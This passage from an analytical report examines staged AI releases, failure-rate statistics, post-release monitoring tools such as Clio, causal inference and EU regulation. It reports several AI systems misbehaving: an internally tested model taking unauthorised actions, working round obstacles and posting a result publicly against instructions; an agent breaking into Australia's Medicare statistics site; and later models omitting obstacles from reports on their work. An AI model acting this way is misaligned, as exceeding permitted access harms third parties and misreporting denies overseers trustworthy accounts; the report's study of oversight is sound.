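| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A logarithmic score depends on the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is about 29% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. Both groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

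These forecasts of model behaviour were too low. In the two 2025 trials, forecasts of what people would achieve with AI were too high. People underestimated how quickly the models would improve and then, after seeing the test scores, overestimated how much the models would help. The second error may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters also overestimated the effects in social-science experiments.

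This pattern also makes it hard to say who is good at forecasting AI. The superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts both times, which made them less accurate in the tournament and more accurate in the biology trial. A habit of expecting little change would explain both results as well as skill does. Two trials are far too few to tell which explanation is right, and both used models that were already out of date when the results appeared.

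There is almost no data for scoring forecasts of effects on a whole society. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the result of the biology trial and 0.2% afterwards. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, both estimates will get nearly perfect scores, although the first is 1.5 times the second.

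## What can a staged release reveal, and when is it too risky a way to learn?

Forecasts of what people will do with AI have a poor record, so a developer might prefer to release a system to a few people first and see what happens. But serious effects may become visible only when it is too late to do much about them. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

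*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and the power to act. The assumption about timing is only partly true of chatbots. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it overnight, even years after launch, but it can't easily change its users' habits or bring back a business that closed because its customers had started asking a chatbot instead.

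Waiting doesn't always provide the missing knowledge. In the colonoscopy studies, researchers still couldn't say whether months of using the software had weakened doctors' skills. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than the order of events, which Collingridge emphasises. It cites a rival account by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that makes uncertainty explicit.

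Writing on responsible innovation often cites the dilemma, as Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge did not think it was hopeless, and he recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Staged release applies this advice by keeping a system's use small while evidence comes in.

### Four ways to divide a release

A developer can stage a release by model size, access group, capability or share of traffic, and decides before each step whether to continue.

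OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In February 2019, it announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a version with 124 million, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

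The nine months gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. But a lack of misuse with the small versions was weak evidence about the large one, since new abilities can appear as models grow. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any of the steps, because anyone could keep a downloaded copy. And it didn't control the timetable alone, since two researchers from Brown University released their own full-size model in August, three months before OpenAI released its largest version.

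In 2026, developers mostly staged releases by giving some groups access before others. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, whose capabilities drew scrutiny from regulators, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). In June, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, as the US government had recommended. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

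OpenAI staged its 3 September release of GPT-6 Astra by both customer and capability. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Semafor, it started with businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities in their systems. A few days' lead might be enough for urgent repairs, but it is far too short to learn how the model changes anyone's work.

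Later releases relied more on restricting capabilities. Google delayed a broad release of Gemini 4 Argon for several weeks over possible misuse, then opened it to paying subscribers in October with tighter limits on the coding tools, according to RTTNews' *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

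OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, making them available in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the programming interface at the same time (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Both models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had given selected organisations early access to GPT-6 Astra, but for the new models it relied on stricter default limits instead. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that these limits make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

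A platform can stage a release by traffic share, giving the new version to perhaps 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone. If it picks the users at random, it can use the others to estimate what would have happened without the new version. A developer that starts with trusted partners has no such comparison, because those partners differ from everyone else.

### What OpenAI learned from a stage inside the company

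A staged release often begins with the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that its users had not authorised and that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. When it met an obstacle, it often kept looking for a way round, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

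OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. It then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

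This is good evidence that a limited stage can find failures that tests miss. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI chose the cases for the rerun because the model had failed in them, so the rerun didn't test the safeguards on new kinds of failure. OpenAI also did not say how many sessions had passed without a serious incident, which is needed to calculate how high the failure rate might still be.

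### How rare a failure can a stage detect?

The earlier calculation for rare failures in tests also applies to a stage. Suppose that a stage consists of *n* independent conversations and that each fails with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the usual 5% level, set this chance to 0.05:

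(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table shows the bound for stages of different sizes and the chance that each would reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures per billion at that bound | Chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure |
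|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a release of one million conversations. If the developer then expands the release to a billion conversations, it should expect about 100 such failures.

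A very popular service can expose much rarer failures with a small share of its traffic. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. In 1% of a week's traffic, or 180 million messages, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would appear about 18 times. Somebody would still have to notice it, and Williams and colleagues expected their audit to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only down to a rate of about 0.003%, which is 300 times as high. If reviewers notice only a fraction *q* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean conversations rises to 3/(*qn*). With *q* at 10%, a million such conversations rule out only rates above 3 in 100,000.

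Conversations are unlikely to be independent when the first users are organisations, because employees of one company tend to ask similar things. Suppose 1,000 companies each have 1,000 conversations with the model, and the correlation between conversations within a company is 0.01. As in the insurance example, correlation raises the variance, here by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11. The million conversations then provide roughly as much information as 91,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3 in a million to about 33 in a million.

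Six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Likewise, a model that shows no problems in the first stage of a release may still fail in later stages.

### Effects that appear only at scale

Some effects have a rate of zero in a small stage, however long it lasts. Suppose a social media platform tests a ranking that gives posts in a new style 20% more audience. Changing its style costs a publisher as much as losing 3% of its audience. If the new ranking covers a share *s* of the audience, the publisher gains 20% × *s* by changing. It will do so only if

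0.20 × *s* > 0.03, or *s* > 15%.

| Audience under the new ranking | Gain from changing style | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 3% | −2.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 3% | −1% |
| 20% | 4% | 3% | +1% |
| 100% | 20% | 3% | +17% |

A trial on 1% of users would correctly measure how people respond to existing posts, but it would not show how publishers would adapt to a full release, because none would change anything during the trial. Facebook's tests before its 2018 ranking change had this limitation. Extending the trial to 10% would produce the same reassuring result, but at 20% every publisher would have a reason to change.

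The last row also overstates how well the publishers do. If the total audience is fixed and all of them adopt the new style, none gains an advantage, so each returns to its original audience after paying the 3%. The platform's users then see only the new style, whether or not they prefer it.

Real publishers have different costs, so the change would be more gradual. If the costs are spread evenly between 1% and 5%, nobody changes until the ranking covers 5% of the audience. A quarter of publishers change at 10%, half at 15% and all of them at 25%. A platform that expanded the ranking in small steps could detect this if it measured what publishers produce and gave them enough time to respond at each step. If it went straight from 1% to everyone, it would see the change only after the full launch.

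### When one user's gain is another's loss

A trial on individual users can also detect an effect that disappears at full scale. Suppose 200 people are looking for work and there are 100 jobs, so each person has a 50% chance of getting one. A platform gives half of them a better recommender, which helps them find suitable jobs sooner. This group takes 60 of the jobs and leaves 40 for the rest. The success rates are 60% and 40%, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points. When everyone has the new recommender, there are still only 100 jobs for 200 people, so the success rate returns to 50%. The comparison failed because the treated users took jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have got, a problem called interference.

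*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts of a few hours. Workers on Timee save job templates to a favourites list and get a notification when an employer posts a shift from one of them. The old recommender showed workers the templates they were most likely to save, even if the employers seldom posted shifts. The new one gives more exposure to templates with recent postings and unfilled places.

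The researchers randomised whole prefectures because workers in the same area compete for the same shifts. They randomly assigned the new recommender to Aomori, while neighbouring Iwate kept the old one. Mountains and limited transport separate the two, so few people commute between them. The experiment ran from 12 January to 11 February 2026.

Aomori gained about nine more matches between workers and shifts per day than Iwate (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 17.6). Each active template also reached slightly more workers. But neither the average number of workers who had saved a template nor the share of places filled changed detectably. Sekiya and colleagues explain that the recommendations changed at once, whereas workers build up their lists of favourites gradually. Employers in both prefectures were already filling about 84% to 85% of places, which left little room for improvement.

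The researchers' simulation had predicted that workers would save fewer templates under the new system, because it no longer chose the ones they were most likely to save. In the live trial, the number saved did not fall significantly. Workers had become more likely to save a template when they saw it, apparently because the new system showed them the same ones less often. The simulation couldn't have predicted this, since it treated the chance of saving a given template as fixed.

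Randomising prefectures reduces interference but leaves very few units to compare. If a large employer had opened in Aomori that month, its effect would have looked like an effect of the recommender. There were two ways to assign the treatment, so a test based on the assignment alone could not give a *p*-value below 0.5. With ten prefectures, five treated, there would be 252 possible assignments and the lowest *p*-value would be about 0.004. Sekiya and colleagues recommend caution for this reason, and their confidence interval relies on day-to-day variation.

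Comparable units are harder to find when the system released is a general chatbot. Its effect on wages or on trust in newspapers may extend across a whole profession or country, and no two countries differ only in whether they have the chatbot.

### Early users and slow effects

Early users in a staged release often use a system differently from later ones. Google said that thousands of its employees had used Gemini 4 Argon for tasks such as improving YouTube's comment system and finding bugs in a drone simulator. Such use is a good test of how well the model writes code, but it provides little evidence about how the model responds to people who are ill or lonely.

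Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 emotional conversations and never in others. If such conversations make up 0.1% of use by businesses and 3% of use by the public, the overall rate is 1 in a million for businesses and 30 in a million for the public. A million business conversations would produce about one harmful reply, which reviewers might miss or dismiss. A developer could correct for this by measuring the failure rate for each type of conversation and reweighting the rates to match public use, as long as the early users had enough conversations of every type. If they had no emotional conversations, the developer would have no failure rate for that type to reweight.

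Some effects also take longer to appear than a stage lasts. Two days of use were enough to expose the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it was visible in single replies. A loss of professional skill or a growing dependence on a chatbot would take months to appear. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so many users would have moved to a later model by the time researchers had measured a six-month effect of the earlier one. It would then be hard to tell which model had caused the effect.

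A company can keep a holdout group on the old version for longer, but people in the group may hear about the new model and use it elsewhere. They will also live among people who have it, so a longer comparison is more prone to interference.

### The dispute over learning by release

Supporters of gradual release claim that real use supplies evidence developers can't get any other way. OpenAI concludes in its account of its long-running model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and the failures it found support this. The Timee trial is independent evidence of the same kind, from a much less dangerous system.

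The other claim is that gradual release gives society time to adapt. This is most convincing when somebody knows what needs fixing. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, and Infobae reports that these flaws were still being disclosed when the model was released. Businesses that learn of such flaws early can protect themselves. It is harder to say what a school or a translator should do with a few extra weeks, particularly if nobody yet knows how the model will affect them.

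Critics object that a staged release makes people test subjects without their consent. Timee did not tell its users which recommender they had. The University of Tokyo's ethics board had approved that trial, and the likely harm was small, but commercial chatbot releases normally get no such review. Even if every user consented, other people affected by what the users do would not have been asked. Supporters can reply that an immediate release to everyone exposes even more people without their consent. That is a fair defence of staging against a full launch, but it doesn't answer critics who think the developer should have gathered more evidence before releasing the system to anybody, or at least have told people that they were part of a test.

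A second objection is that competition pushes companies on to the next stage whatever they find. The timing of the November releases gives this some support. According to TecAdmin, all three big American developers released new flagship models within ten days, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. This doesn't prove that anyone cut short a safety test, and companies do sometimes stop. The same article reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. But outsiders learn of these decisions mainly from the companies themselves, and a company that decides against a pause has little reason to announce it.

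The most serious objection to a staged release is that it can cause harm nobody can undo. In one incident from OpenAI's July account, the model posted a result on a public website although it had been told to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Six later record-breaking entries in a public competition cite it, and a model from another company also built on it. The result was a harmless improvement in training small language models, but a stolen password or a working attack would be just as hard to withdraw once posted.

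Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove this risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. Models that OpenAI was testing took part in the breach at Hugging Face in summer 2026, before any of them had been released publicly. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that Astra was not one of them.

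### What a useful stage requires

A developer should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because once it has seen the failures it can easily persuade itself that a higher limit is acceptable. Suppose it can accept a particular kind of failure once in a million conversations but not five times in a million. In a stage of two million conversations, it would expect two failures at the acceptable rate and ten at the unacceptable one. A rule to stop at six or more failures would wrongly stop an acceptable system 1.7% of the time and fail to stop an unacceptable one 6.7% of the time.

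Published criteria would also help outsiders interpret decisions such as OpenAI's in autumn 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work. Infobae, citing the system card for GPT-6.2, says that the new models' reports on their work more often leave out obstacles they met, and that OpenAI was still investigating why. GPT-6.2 may still report much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot tell without a stated threshold and a comparable measurement of both.

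The stage must also last long enough for the effect to appear and for someone to analyse it before the next step. A few days can be enough for crashes, insults or obvious flattery, but a month was too short for Timee's lists of favourites. If a developer can't wait for a slow effect, it should at least not treat failing to see the effect in the first weeks as evidence that it is absent.

The developer must also have a working way to withdraw the model. Companies can do this when the model runs on their own computers. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 Anthropic had shut down all access to some of its models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. Withdrawal becomes harder as customers build the model into their work, so a developer should test the procedure while there are still few customers.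 Once people can download a model, as they could with GPT-2, the developer cannot withdraw it, so each stage needs as much evidence as a final release.

Finally, the harm that can occur during the stage must be limited. Let π be the probability that a system has a serious fault, *L* the loss if the faulty system goes into full use, *s* the share of that use in the stage, and *d* the probability that the stage reveals the fault in time. If harm grows in proportion to use and the developer withdraws the system as soon as it finds the fault, the expected loss is

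π*L* × [*s* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)].

With a stage of 1% and a 90% chance of detection, the term in brackets is 0.109, so staging avoids about 89% of the expected loss. With only a 10% chance of detection, the term is 0.901 and staging avoids about 10%. But if a few users could cause the whole loss, for example by spreading a dangerous virus, the harm no longer grows in proportion to use. The expected loss can then be close to π*L* even in a very small stage, and the developer detects the fault only after the damage has happened.

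Evidence that a staged release can do only limited harm must come from before the release, so even people who prefer to learn from release need forecasts of the model's behaviour. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that evidence is mixed. In Irregular's tests, the model could not break into any fully protected target and solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. But in OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released 75 days earlier. Limits found in tests of one version may therefore not apply to the next.

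## What can monitoring after release detect, and what does it miss?

Deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about a released system's use, outputs and effects. Once everyone can use a system, its developer has far more evidence than any test or early stage could supply, but most of it is about conversations. The table separates four things that monitoring can track.

| What to monitor | Who holds the data | How they gather it | Main blind spot |
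|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of uses | The developer, or business customers that keep their own logs | Sorting a sample of conversations by topic | Rare uses, and logs the developer can't read |
| The rate of bad outputs | The developer, or the same business customers | Grading a sample of replies, and reading complaints | Replies that look fine but are wrong for that user |
| What happens to users | Users, doctors, schools and employers | Surveys, trials and records such as medical files | Hardly anyone links these records to use of the system |
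| Changes in markets or institutions | Statistical offices, companies and websites | Official statistics, sales and traffic figures | Many other causes, and few unaffected groups for comparison |

In the notation of the first section, a developer's logs are a good source for the input distribution *D* and the failure rate *p*(*c* | *M*, *D*), so OpenAI could use them to check its forecasts for GPT-5.4. But the logs contain very little about the outcome *Y*. If someone who asked a chatbot about chest pain ends up in hospital, the developer's log won't record it, and the hospital probably won't know about the chatbot.

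### How Clio summarises conversations

A popular chatbot has too many conversations for people to read, and many are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to deal with both problems. It has four main steps:

1. **Summarise.** A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
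2. **Cluster.** Software turns each summary into an embedding and groups summaries whose embeddings are similar.
3. **Label.** A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description. The system then arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
4. **Apply privacy thresholds.** The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model reads the remaining descriptions and removes those that contain private information.

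Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations. They can find uses they hadn't thought of beforehand, and the method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may wander between topics more than artificial ones, so Clio could be less accurate on them. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could get private information from Clio's summaries, in tests on a local copy with artificial medical chats.

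Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without the size thresholds, and they can trace its results to individual accounts. They found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them. Staff also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, because they didn't think they could predict every risk. Clio has also exposed gaps in Anthropic's other safeguards. In one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the usual filters had flagged only 31% of the conversations.

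Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare ones. If a study samples *n* conversations and drops groups smaller than *m*, a use normally has to make up at least *m*/*n* of them to appear as a group. With 250,000 conversations and a minimum of 50, that is 1 in 5,000. A use that makes up 0.01% of conversations would appear in only about 25, so its group would be dropped. This is a serious limitation, because OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A higher minimum would protect privacy better but hide more of these cases.

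### What later studies of Claude have shown

Anthropic has used the same approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface were automation, meaning the customer handed over a task rather than working on it with the model, compared with about 50% of uses on the Claude.ai website. People are less likely to notice a bad output when they have handed over the whole task, so monitoring matters more for those tasks.

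But developers are losing access to the logs of business use. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in November 2026 Anthropic began letting companies keep the records of its most capable models on their own cloud services. Software scans the records for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets an alert without the data. OpenAI lets eligible customers have their data deleted and is testing a system that would hide prompts from the company even while the model processes them. These arrangements protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for developers to discover problems that the software doesn't scan for.

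The March 2026 report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in more of their conversations than newer users did. PPC Land (2026) reports that the gap remained after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. People may learn to use Claude better over time, but the gap could also arise because disappointed users leave. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 40%, for an average of 60%. If nobody improves but half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the average among those who remain is 67%.

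For its June report, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with small daily samples. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An estimate of *D* from one week in April would therefore have been wrong for the rest of the year.

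For the June report, Anthropic also studied what happens outside the conversation, which it admits it had previously been unable to see. It linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Those who delegated the most expected AI to take over more of their tasks but were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. These findings are about expectations rather than outcomes, and the respondents were not typical workers. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The study also left out people who seldom used Claude, so it could not have included a translator who had lost her clients to Claude but didn't use it herself.

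Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could check their reports for accuracy, privacy and confidential information, but had no other say over the findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved delegating a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. These findings are useful evidence about reliance, but they don't show how the tasks turned out.

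METR's early results suggest that newer models save people more time. The time a task took with Claude is recorded, but the time it would have taken without AI is Claude's estimate. METR found that such estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study, but they could still be consistently too high or too low. If a task takes 60 minutes with Claude and would have taken 80 without it, the saving is 25%. If Claude's estimates are always 50% too high, it will estimate 120 minutes and the saving will look like 50%, even though its estimates correlate perfectly with the true times.

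The results also depend on how researchers phrase their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

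Privacy reviewers from Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic thinks the kind of attack they have in mind is possible but far too difficult for the reward. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which will make rare uses even harder for outside researchers to see.

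### Did the system cause the change?

Even good data on outcomes don't show what caused them. In 2017, New Jersey adopted an algorithm that scores the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. But they point out that jurisdictions often adopt such tools along with other reforms, so it is hard to tell how much the algorithm contributed.

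The most reliable comparison is with a randomly chosen holdout group that stays on the old version, because later differences between the groups should then be due to the new version or to chance. Such a comparison can last for years if someone keeps the right records. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven student advising raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points.

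Chatbot companies have enough users to detect small effects by keeping a holdout group on the old version, but they don't have enough data on outcomes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users develops a certain illness each year and a new version raises this to 1.2 in 1,000. Comparing a holdout group of about 200,000 people with a much larger group on the new version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The holdout group would be only 0.2% of a service with 100 million users, but the company would still need to find out who had fallen ill.

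A company can also launch a system region by region, preferably in random order, and compare the regions that have it with those that don't have it yet. As in the Timee trial, comparing whole regions reduces interference between users. But the comparison ends when the last region gets the system.

Regions differ to begin with, so researchers usually compare changes rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a health chatbot launches in some regions, and researchers count doctor's appointments per person per year.

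| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the chatbot | 5.0 | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| Other regions | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

The estimated effect is

(5.8 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = 0.3 appointments.

In a before-and-after comparison, the chatbot's estimated effect would have been the full 0.8. The calculation assumes that without the chatbot, appointments would have risen by 0.5 in both groups. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether appointments changed by the same amount in both groups in earlier years. If appointments in the launch regions had always risen by 0.1 more than in the other regions, the estimated effect would be only 0.2.

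The estimate is also wrong if the chatbot affects the other regions. Let τ be its true effect where it launched and σ its effect elsewhere. The method measures the difference between them, so

τ − σ = 0.3.

Suppose some people in the other regions use the chatbot through relatives, which adds 0.1 appointments there. Then σ = 0.1 and the true effect is 0.4, so the estimate is too low. Suppose instead that all regions share a limited supply of online doctors, and the chatbot's users take appointments that others would have had. If this reduces appointments in the other regions by 0.1, then σ = −0.1 and the true effect is 0.2, so the estimate is too high. If an effect reaches every region equally, such as a change in national newspapers, then σ equals τ and the estimate is zero.

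The research on Stack Overflow may have underestimated the fall in posting if some people on the comparison forums also switched to ChatGPT.

### Eighty-four days to report a break-in

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was part of an internal test, not a released product, but the case is unusually well documented, and monitoring a released system could involve the same delays.

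OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents presented to the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

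| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the site | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the break-in | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | 85 |
| Staff confirm that the site has a vulnerability | 15 September | 89 |

Apparently nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 days, based on the discovery date in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI had the evidence in its own records but found the break-in only when it went back over billions of test and training runs. The Australian government's systems had not detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

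OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had many runs to check, and a false alarm would have wasted Services Australia's time. But the agency confirmed the vulnerability four days after reading the email, with a weekend in between. OpenAI could probably have sent a provisional warning much earlier.

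It sent the email to an address that the public uses to report security problems, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Telephoning a named official would have saved days rather than months.

### How regulators learn about side effects

Medicines regulators also have to find harms that testing missed. Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal a side effect that occurs in one in 50,000 patients. After approval, doctors and patients can report suspected reactions to the regulator, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. In the EU and the United States, companies generally have 15 days to pass on the most serious kinds of report.

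Regulators then look for combinations that occur unusually often. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, of which 50 concern liver damage, while all other drugs together have 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern liver damage. The ratio of the two shares is

(50 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 5.

This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the drug makes liver damage five times as likely. Most reactions go unreported, news coverage can produce a burst of reports, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without a reaction.

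Unlike developers' logs, a similar system for AI would not depend on the developer to notice a harm or disclose it. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had noticed anything. But chatbots would be harder to track than medicines. Doctors normally ask patients what drugs they take, but seldom ask which chatbot they use. A drug also keeps the same formula for years, whereas developers may replace a model after a few months.

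### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its broadest monitoring duties on two groups. The first is companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

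The Act also covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps select job applicants or control a medical device. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Under the original 2024 text, providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and less for deaths and some other cases.

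The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

The start date for the monitoring rules is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as having applied to systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that is right, manufacturers must report serious incidents two years before they have to meet the main safety requirements. A manufacturer might object that the reporting duty can't apply yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't either.

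The amended Act also gives providers a reason to monitor misuse. From 2 December 2026, it bans certain systems that can generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably do this must have reasonable safeguards to prevent such images and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A provider that ignored these reports would therefore risk selling a banned system.

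Incident reporting works best for sudden harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure. A gradual loss of skill among doctors, or a decline in trust in newspapers, would be very hard to report as an incident because nobody could say when it happened.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering such effects. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections, public health, children and users' well-being, among other things. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. These rules cover a chatbot only if it counts as one of these platforms or search engines.

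Approved researchers can also request data that a platform has not published. They apply through a national regulator, under a procedure that took effect on 29 October 2025. The data could help them study how a ranking rule affects what people see. But a platform can hand over only the data it has, and if it launched a feature everywhere at once, there may be no group without the feature to use for comparison.

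### From a signal to a decision

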